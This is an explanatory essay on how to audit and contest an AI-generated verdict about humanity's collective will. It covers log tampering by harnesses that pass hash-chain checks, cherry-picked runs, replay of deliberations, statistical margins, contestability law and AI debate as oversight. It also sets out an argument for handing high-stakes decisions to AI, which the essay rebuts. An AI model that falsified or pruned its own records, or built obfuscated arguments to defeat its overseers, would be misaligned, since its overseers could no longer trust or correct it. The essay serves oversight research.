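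These commitments would have exposed the colleagues who changed their data before an audit, but they don't stop an operator from trying different procedures in private and committing only to the one it likes. Luck alone would help the operator a little. If the true share of runs ending in "wait" is 50% and the operator runs 20 separate sets of 1,000, the highest share will be about 53% on average. Different orders or participants could produce much larger differences. An operator could also publish 20 commitments and reveal only one, unless the custodian numbers them and asks about the other 19.

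### What an intact log can leave out

A log can be authentic and unaltered but still incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this for an operator that writes its own log. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the operator ran 1,000 deliberations and logged them all. In the second, it also ran another 1,000 with the arguments reversed and did not log them. The log is the same in both histories, and every signature and fingerprint is valid. A rule that uses only the log must give the same result for both, so a rule that returns "there were no other runs" for the first history will be wrong about the second.

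Zhao's proof assumes that the operator never invents entries and that outside parties' records are accurate. Even under those assumptions, a claim that the log is complete is much harder to support than to refute. A single genuine run that appears in an outside record but not in the log refutes the claim. To support it, the council needs evidence that would have revealed any missing run. When neither kind of evidence exists, Zhao recommends calling the claim undecidable and naming the missing record.

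Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this problem on AI agents that write code. A program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and normally writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, because the harness had calculated it from the false entries.

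Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and left both the reply and the rejection out of the saved log. Replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program with one model, for this or a similar reason. An operator's software could similarly drop a simulated deliberation that ended in an unexpected format. If participants who wanted to settle tended to write longer answers, and longer answers broke the format more often, the published result would be biased.

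Careful reading does not reliably show whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. One of the best AI readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while a panel of people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had far more success when they kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model and compared it with the log in both directions. In a test whose rules they had fixed before the logs existed, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs.

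The researchers made the alterations themselves and the tasks involved coding, but the reason the method works applies more widely. For the star verdict, the company that supplies the model could be the second writer, if it is independent of the operator. Its count of requests would show whether the operator had run 1,000 deliberations or 2,000. If the operator runs the model on its own computers, an outside custodian would have to control access to the model for this project. Even then, the ledger covers only what passes through it, so the operator must have no other copy of the model to practice on. That is hard to guarantee if anyone can download the model's weights.

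### Running the deliberations again

Replay means running the recorded process again to see whether it gives the recorded result. A case from cryptography shows how convincing replay can be and what it can miss.

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now protect much of the internet's traffic. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the starting numbers, called seeds, without explanation. Anyone could check that a given curve followed from its seed, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda notes in an earlier post that the standard described the curves as generated "verifiably at random". But the check didn't show how the seed had been chosen, and some people suspected that the NSA had chosen seeds that produced weak curves.

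The best available explanation was the recollection of Jerry Solinas, who worked at the agency. He believed he had produced the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", though he had forgotten the exact words. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its Claude model, found that the seeds had instead come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the published seeds. For example, starting the generator from 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, gives the seed of the widely used curve P-256 as the 1,842nd candidate.

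The chance that a wrong recipe would reproduce a particular seed is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, even counting every start and candidate it could have used. Two years contain about 63 million possible starting seconds, and the procedure tried up to about 7,000 candidates from one start, which makes some 440 billion combinations. A 160-bit seed has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values.

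The replay also showed that the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. For P-256, an earlier candidate from the same start was also valid. Nobody knows why the agency skipped the others, though Valsorda suggests that a bug in the 1990s software may be responsible. He calculates that even if the agency had freely chosen the starting time and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options, which he judges too few to find a curve from a small class of weak ones. The record therefore still lacks a rule for selecting among valid seeds, but the replay shows that the agency could have gained little by choosing among them.

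The council's experts should therefore replay whole transcripts as well as the verdict. A replay from a false record could easily produce the verdict "wait", since a wrong procedure might give that answer half the time. It would be far less likely to produce the same thousands of words in order.

Replaying a language model exactly is harder than replaying a random number generator. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. A machine that kept only four digits would calculate 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 1,000 if it worked from left to right, because it would round each sum down. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1,000.8 and round up to 1,001. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. The order can depend on the type of chip or on how many other requests the system is handling. When two tokens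 are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the transcript may then differ.

The operator can avoid this by using software that always adds in the same order, though it runs more slowly. The experts can also check a transcript without generating it again. In the earlier example, where "wait" had a probability of 73%, the software could pick "wait" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.73. If the operator saved the random number, say 0.41, the experts can feed the recorded text back into the model, recalculate the probabilities and confirm that 0.41 selects "wait". Rounding might move the boundary to 0.7300001, but that would change the choice only if the random number were almost exactly on the boundary. A few mismatches in a long transcript would be normal, but many would suggest that it was generated with a different model or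 different settings.

The amount of data is manageable. If each of 1,000 deliberations runs to 20,000 tokens, the text and random numbers would fit in a few hundred megabytes. Saving a million activations per token would take about 40 terabytes, but the experts can recompute the ones they need. This is possible only if the model's weights are kept after the developer replaces the model. The custodian should therefore hold a copy of the weights, or at least a fingerprint of them and the developer's promise to keep them.

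### A thousand simulated deliberations

Suppose the operator simulates 1,000 deliberations, each with 11 participants who hear the arguments for waiting before any others and vote at the end. "Wait" wins in 62% of them. The operator then runs another 1,000 with the arguments in reverse order, and the share falls to 48%.

The first thing to work out is how much of this could be chance. For a share *p* of *n* independent runs,

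standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

About 95% of the time, the result will be within two standard errors of what an unlimited number of runs would give, so the range is roughly 59% to 65%. For the reversed order it is 45% to 51%. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(1.53² + 1.58²) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The difference of 14 points is more than six times as large, so the order clearly affects the result. More runs wouldn't remove this effect. Doing 100,000 runs in the original order would reduce the margin on the 62% to only 0.3 points, but it wouldn't show what happens in the other order.

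These margins hold only if the operator fixed the number of runs in advance. If there were no preference either way, an operator who checked after every 100 runs and stopped as soon as the usual 95% test showed a winner would announce a false winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The record therefore needs both the planned and the actual number of runs.

The verdict also depends on the rule of aggregation.

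| Rule | Original order (62%) | Reverse order (48%) | Both together (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half decides | Wait | Settle, but too close to call | Wait |
| At least 60% decides | Wait, but too close to call | No agreement | No agreement |

An operator free to choose the rule and the order afterwards could report any of the three verdicts and support it with authentic data.

Combining the two orders gives 55%, with a margin of error of about two points. This is better than reporting either order alone, but it covers only two of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten arguments. If the operator shuffled the arguments separately for each run, the margin of error would include the effect of order. The average would still not show how easily the participants changed their minds, so the record should also break down the results by which argument came first.

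A count of deliberations also hides how the participants voted. If "wait" won 620 deliberations by 6 votes to 5 and lost the other 380 by 11 to 0, only 34% of the simulated participants wanted to wait. The record must therefore contain every vote and the transcripts of the 380 dissenting runs, including the reasons participants gave. If most of those transcripts mention the danger of keeping humanity on one planet, the council most needs to examine that argument.

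The sampling error doesn't account for any of the ways the AI might misrepresent people. All 2,000 deliberations came from one model, so if its training made its characters too cautious, they would be too cautious in every run. The effect of order has two possible explanations. Real people might also reach different conclusions depending on what they heard first, in which case the council's question may have no single answer. Or the simulated participants might be easier to sway than real ones. Nobody can tell from the record which is true, but the operator could test the second explanation by giving real groups the same arguments in both orders.

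The operator's record should therefore give both shares with their margins, the 14-point difference, the number of runs planned and completed, every vote, and the aggregation rule, with proof of when the operator chose it. If the operator had committed beforehand to majority rule and the original order, its procedure does yield "wait". But under the heading of what the result does not establish, the operator would have to add that "wait" lost its majority when the same participants heard the same arguments in reverse order. Yudkowsky's design would leave a question pending if the results varied too widely, and a 14-point swing across the halfway mark seems a good reason to do that here.

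## How such a verdict could be challenged

A verdict is contestable only if outsiders can get its grounds tested and, if it fails the test, get it changed. A record can let them find a fault without giving them any way to get it fixed. Lyons and colleagues mention a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 230 social media users had appealed against a platform's moderation decisions. Many had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions for appealing or never replied.

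### Errors nearby and errors in the verdict

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish four levels of contestability for decisions about individuals, such as whether a bank grants a loan. They rank the levels by how strong a reason each gives for reversing the decision. The table lists the strongest first and adds an invented example for the star verdict.

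| Level | What the objector shows | Loan | Star verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the fact that matters. | The rejected applicant would have repaid. | People would in fact choose to settle. |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the evidence. | With correct data, the applicant is a low risk. | With a corrected briefing, most simulated deliberations end in "settle". |
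| Somewhere contestability | The system decides some similar case wrongly. | It rejects a very similar applicant who is a low risk. | The AI also says "wait" about a colony that people could recall within a week. |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | Its probabilities are off in some similar case. | Asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. | A higher risk of disaster on Earth makes "wait" more likely. |

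Objectors can't reach the top level on the star question, because nobody can observe what people would conclude. They can reach the second level, but probably not with the usual explanations, which describe how a system responds to slightly different inputs. If a bank's model favors people who ask for larger loans, something is probably wrong with it, but the model can be wrong about similar applicants and still be right about a given one. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so finding one in a similar case is little more than a reason to look harder. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for three popular explanation methods. They expect it to hold for readings of a model's internals, but they haven't analyzed those.

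They think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is incorrect data. Another is relevant evidence that the system never considered, as when a student accused of cheating produces early drafts and a version history. The third is disagreement among models that are equally well supported. If 65% of such models approve a loan and 35% reject it, one of the two groups is wrong, so

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller share = 35%

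The star verdict has rival procedures rather than rival models. If 7 of 20 equally defensible procedures gave "settle", the same reasoning would give a randomly chosen procedure at least a 35% chance of being wrong. This assumes that there is a right answer, and it wouldn't show which answer that is. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group's will is indeterminate and doesn't exist apart from the procedures people use to represent it. If they are right, some disagreements between procedures have no correct resolution, and in those cases the operator shouldn't present either answer as what people would conclude.

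### Who chooses the explanation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine statements such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". These are easy to produce and understand, but many of them are true at once. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skill service jobs that used a personality test in hiring. To object, he needed to know whether a better test score would have got him an interview. An employer could have told him, perhaps just as truthfully, that more work experience would have got him one.

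An operator that wanted to protect the star verdict could do the same. It might report that the AI would have answered "settle" if the journey took only a week, which is true but uninformative, and leave out what the AI answers when the arguments come in a different order.

Objectors may also have to test changes in combination. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model would still reject an applicant after changing only their race to white or only their gender to male, but would accept them if both were changed. With *n* suspect features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check. The eight idealizing choices behind the star verdict would give 255, even with only one alternative for each.

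A counterfactual explanation is the wrong tool for finding some faults. If a bank may have recorded someone's debts incorrectly, the simplest way to check is to show that person the file.

Huang and Grote would let the person affected choose which changes to test, with help from a caseworker who knows the system. They would limit the number of queries, because unlimited access could let someone copy the model or extract private data. They also distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. This distinction is useful for the star verdict, where an objector may be able to point to a fault but not calculate its effect.

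European law provides less than this. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can demand an explanation when an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. Going by the dates in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, which legislators amended in 2026, this right appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules for the high-risk systems it refers to apply only from December 2, 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms in its October 2026 update, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

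The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further and lets people contest significant decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. The star verdict is advice about humanity's future rather than a decision about a particular person, so it would probably fall outside both laws, and the council would have to write its own rules.

### Five grounds and their tests

| Ground | Example | Test |
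|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing input | The briefing understates the risk of disaster on Earth. | Correct it and rerun the deliberations. |
| Contested idealizing choice | The operator simulated only people alive today. | Change that choice, keep everything else the same and rerun. |
| Bad step | The AI reasons that nobody could help a colony because nobody could recall it. | Have experts examine the argument. |
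| False report | The page says that irreversible mistakes decided the matter. | Make the mistakes reversible in the question and see whether the answer changes. |
| Omission | The operator left some deliberations out of its log. | Compare the log with the model supplier's own count. |

If correcting a factual error reverses the verdict, the operator has little basis for defending it. A challenge to a contested choice is harder to win, even if changing the choice also reverses the verdict, because the operator can reply that its original choice was better. For example, an objector who wants the simulation to include future generations has to argue that including them is at least as reasonable as leaving them out, and rerunning the simulation can't settle that.

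A false report removes the council's reason for accepting "wait", though it doesn't show that "wait" is wrong. The operator should then have to find out what produced the verdict or issue a new one. Missing runs may turn out to be harmless, but the operator is the one who can produce them, and the council shouldn't rely on the verdict until the operator does.

The table doesn't list dislike of the verdict as a ground for challenge. Showing only that most people today disagree with "wait" gives no reason to change it, because the verdict isn't about present opinion.

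### One challenge from filing to ruling

Suppose the operator shuffles the arguments separately for each run to deal with the effect of order. "Wait" now wins 580 of 1,000 deliberations. The operator had committed to majority rule beforehand, so it issues the verdict and publishes the file.

An astronomer who thinks the verdict is mistaken starts with the 420 deliberations that ended in "settle", where the AI has already written out the best case it could find against its own verdict. The risk of a disaster on Earth comes up in 290 of them (69%), but in only 150 of the 580 that ended in "wait" (26%). Participants who already wanted to settle may have brought up the risk to support their position, so this difference doesn't prove that the risk changed anyone's vote. But it gives the astronomer a reason to check the briefing's figure for the risk, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. The figure in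 the study the briefing relies on is 1 in 1,000, so someone added a zero by mistake.

The astronomer then needs the right to object, which lawyers call standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that someone who sues needs a concrete injury of their own, not just a grievance they share with everybody. Under that rule nobody could challenge the star verdict, because it attributes an opinion to all of humanity. The council therefore needs a broader rule. It might accept objections from any council member or any 100 residents, and appoint an advocate for people who can't object, such as future generations. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, reports a similar distinction between individual and collective challenges, and another between courts and other channels.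 A review panel independent of both the operator and the council would probably be quicker than a court and could include people who understand the tests.

The astronomer collects 100 signatures and files within the 60-day limit. The filing includes the ground (wrong input), the quoted line from the briefing and the study. Because the objectors can't run the model, at this stage they have to show only that the error is real and could plausibly matter, not that it changed the verdict.

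Once they have done that, the burden of proof should pass to the operator. Huang and Grote describe the usual division of labor, in which the person affected must find the error in a particular decision, while developers and authorities must show that their system is reliable in general. Here the operator wrote the briefing, chose the procedure and asked people to rely on the result, so it seems fair that the operator should bear the risk if a corrected test is inconclusive.

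The outside custodian who holds the stored model, rather than either side, runs that test by changing the one figure and running another 1,000 deliberations. Before the test starts, the panel sets the rule for interpreting the result. The objection fails unless correcting the figure lowers the share for "wait" by more than chance would explain. If the share does fall by that much, the verdict stands only if the whole range within the new margin of error is above 50%.

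| New share for "wait" | Range allowing for chance | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 53% to 59% | The verdict stands, with a corrected briefing. |
| 51% | 48% to 54% | The panel suspends the verdict. |
| 46% | 43% to 49% | The operator must withdraw the verdict. |

The result is 46%, a drop of 12 points. The drop is more than five times its standard error, so the panel orders the operator to withdraw "wait". The panel doesn't announce "settle" in its place, but the operator may issue "settle" as a new verdict with its own record. Anyone who thinks the figure of 1 in 1,000 is too high can then challenge that verdict.

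### A second AI as critic

The objectors could easily recognize a misplaced zero, but a bad step in a long argument is much harder to find. A second AI could help. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue for opposite answers, with a person judging the debate and the winner receiving the reward. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

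A debate can also shrink the judge's task. Suppose the case for waiting rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. The critic picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows a single path and has to decide only the claim at its end. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could in theory get right answers to a far larger class of problems than a single adviser could prove to the same judge. In complexity theory, the class grows from NP to PSPACE, which includes working out who wins in many board games.

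Experiments give some support for using debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models that could read it, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which judges already had opinions. Debate improved the judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points more than a single AI adviser did, though judges who started out skeptical of mainstream science gained less.

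Both studies used questions with known answers, and the debaters in the first could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine. On the star question, though, the claim at the end of the path might be that people who had reflected for longer would care more about irreversible mistakes, and the judge would have nothing to check that against. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used models as judges. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

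### When neither side can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more basic problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that even an expert opponent, who knows the conclusion is false, can't say which step is wrong. Suppose the argument needs 1,000 claims to be true, and each looks 99.9% certain. If the chances of error are independent, the probability that all the claims are true is

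0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so the argument probably fails. But whichever claim the critic attacks will almost certainly turn out to be sound, and the judge will conclude that the critic had no case.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. The critic gives each claim a probability instead of having to name the false one, and the defender has to pick a claim and argue that its probability is too low or too high. In the example, the critic would assign 99.9% to every claim, which implies only 37% for the whole argument. The defender can't rescue the argument unless it knows something about a particular claim that the critic doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules without far more computing power than its opponent.

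The proof requires a stable conclusion, one that tiny changes in the claims' probabilities don't reverse. The 1,000-claim argument fails this condition badly, because raising each claim's probability from 99.9% to 99.95% would make the whole 61% likely. A verdict that depends on how heavily the AI weighs a few large considerations may be similarly unstable. So the new rules are a theoretical advance, but they could easily fail to cover the star question.

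The two debaters may also share a blind spot, especially if they are copies of one model. A critic from another developer would be better, though developers train on much of the same text. It is probably safest to have a critic search the file and draft objections on the four grounds that have an independent test. The judge can then use the rerun or the supplier's count to check whether the critic was right, without having to find it persuasive.

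### Reasoning that people can't follow

Someone could object that such challenges can't work for the verdicts that matter most. Yudkowsky expected some conclusions to be so distant that people today would find them incomprehensible, and nobody can point out a bad step in an argument they don't understand.

The astronomer didn't need to understand 1,000 deliberations to spot a wrong figure in the briefing, though finding a bad step would have required it. Someone who suspects that the operator chose its simulated participants unfairly can have them selected again without following what they said to each other. These tests look at the reasoning's inputs and outputs, much as doctors can test a drug before anyone knows how it works.

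Even with a correct briefing and a complete log, rerunning the AI would not reveal a subtle mistake that it made in every run. The council can reduce the damage from such mistakes by demanding more before it relies on a verdict that experts can't follow, particularly if the decision would be hard to undo.

### Challenges without end

Another worry is that the objections will never end. Each of the eight choices has many alternatives, and a group that wanted to block a verdict could file a separate objection for each alternative.

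Chance would help them if the panel used a careless rule. Suppose the true share for "wait" is 54% and the panel suspends the verdict whenever a rerun's margin of error reaches down to 50%. A rerun of 1,000 deliberations would then have about a 28% chance of suspending the verdict, even if the objector had changed something irrelevant. After five such challenges, the chance of at least one suspension would be

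1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 81%

This is why the astronomer's panel also required a drop larger than chance would explain. With many challenges, some would still meet that rule by luck, so the panel should confirm a surprising result with a second set of runs. It can also set a deadline, hear all objections on the same ground together, and reopen a settled point only for new evidence.

Delay favors waiting, because no ships leave while either verdict is suspended. If the panel suspends "wait", the result is what the verdict recommended, but suspending "settle" lets the people who wanted to wait get their way without winning the argument. A fair process would therefore need a stricter time limit for challenges to "settle", although a mistaken launch is also harder to undo than a mistaken wait, which is a reason to allow more time. No time limit is neutral, so the council should choose one before it knows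 the verdict.

The problem is less serious if the verdict is only advice. Revel and Pénigaud want collective judgments produced with AI to guide people like a compass, and they warn against using these judgments to make binding decisions or to rationalize political outcomes afterwards. On that view, the council can still make its own decision while a challenge is pending, knowing that the advice is in dispute.

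### Deferring to a better reasoner

The most ambitious objection is that people shouldn't second-guess the AI at all. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and revise their values as they learn. On this view, giving people a veto over such an AI would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, because the AI could be wiser, kinder and much faster than people. Human societies also have a long record of terrible moral errors, and people often keep doing things they have become convinced are wrong.

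The post also argues that people readily accept the moral changes they don't mind, so the errors left for an AI to correct will mostly be ones they are attached to. People would then object most to the advice most worth having.

That last argument is strong against letting people reject verdicts they dislike, but much weaker against the five grounds. The astronomer didn't overrule the AI's judgment about what people would want, and even a brilliant reasoner will get the wrong answer if given a figure with an extra zero. If the AI is better at this than people are, it should welcome the correction.

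The chess comparison also leaves out that we know Carlsen is good because he wins games, which even a beginner can check, whereas verdicts about idealized reflection have no score. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that evidence is needed and would hand over power only to AIs that show no sign of scheming, remain willing to change their minds and have done well with lower-stakes decisions. One suggested test of philosophical ability is asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best humans. That would partly measure how convincing its arguments are, and a sufficiently able AI might be able to convince philosophers of several incompatible answers while saying only things it believed. The post also proposes that AIs from competing companies must agree before people act on their plans, and that early handovers should be reversible. Both safeguards would work better with a process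 for finding faults.

Some alignment researchers have tried to define when deference makes sense. In their terms, Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a claim if learning that he gives it a probability of, say, 70% would lead her to give it 70% too. Endorsement can be a mistake, because Bob might be drunk or might have talked Alice into trusting him. So they call reasoning "legitimate" if it deserves endorsement, whether or not it gets it. An AI that maximized endorsement would tend to exploit weaknesses in people's judgment. An AI that aimed at legitimacy would give no weight to a conclusion that people would reach only because the AI had manipulated them, even if it could predict that they would be delighted with the result.

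For the star question, this means a simulated participant's change of mind should count only if it came about legitimately. This standard identifies what the dispute over the asteroid film should be about, but doesn't resolve it. People's standards of legitimacy can conflict, so nobody is likely to find a short definition that an operator could program in once and for all. The researchers who favor this approach expect people and AIs to improve their understanding of legitimacy together over time. Objections to particular verdicts would be natural cases to learn from.

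Challenges could also supply some of the track record that the chess comparison assumes. If independent objectors challenged 100 randomly chosen, comparable verdicts and every one survived, the council could be 95% confident that such challenges would overturn fewer than about 3% of verdicts like them. It would then have a fair reason to rely on the next verdict without testing everything again. The figure would cover only faults that objectors can find.
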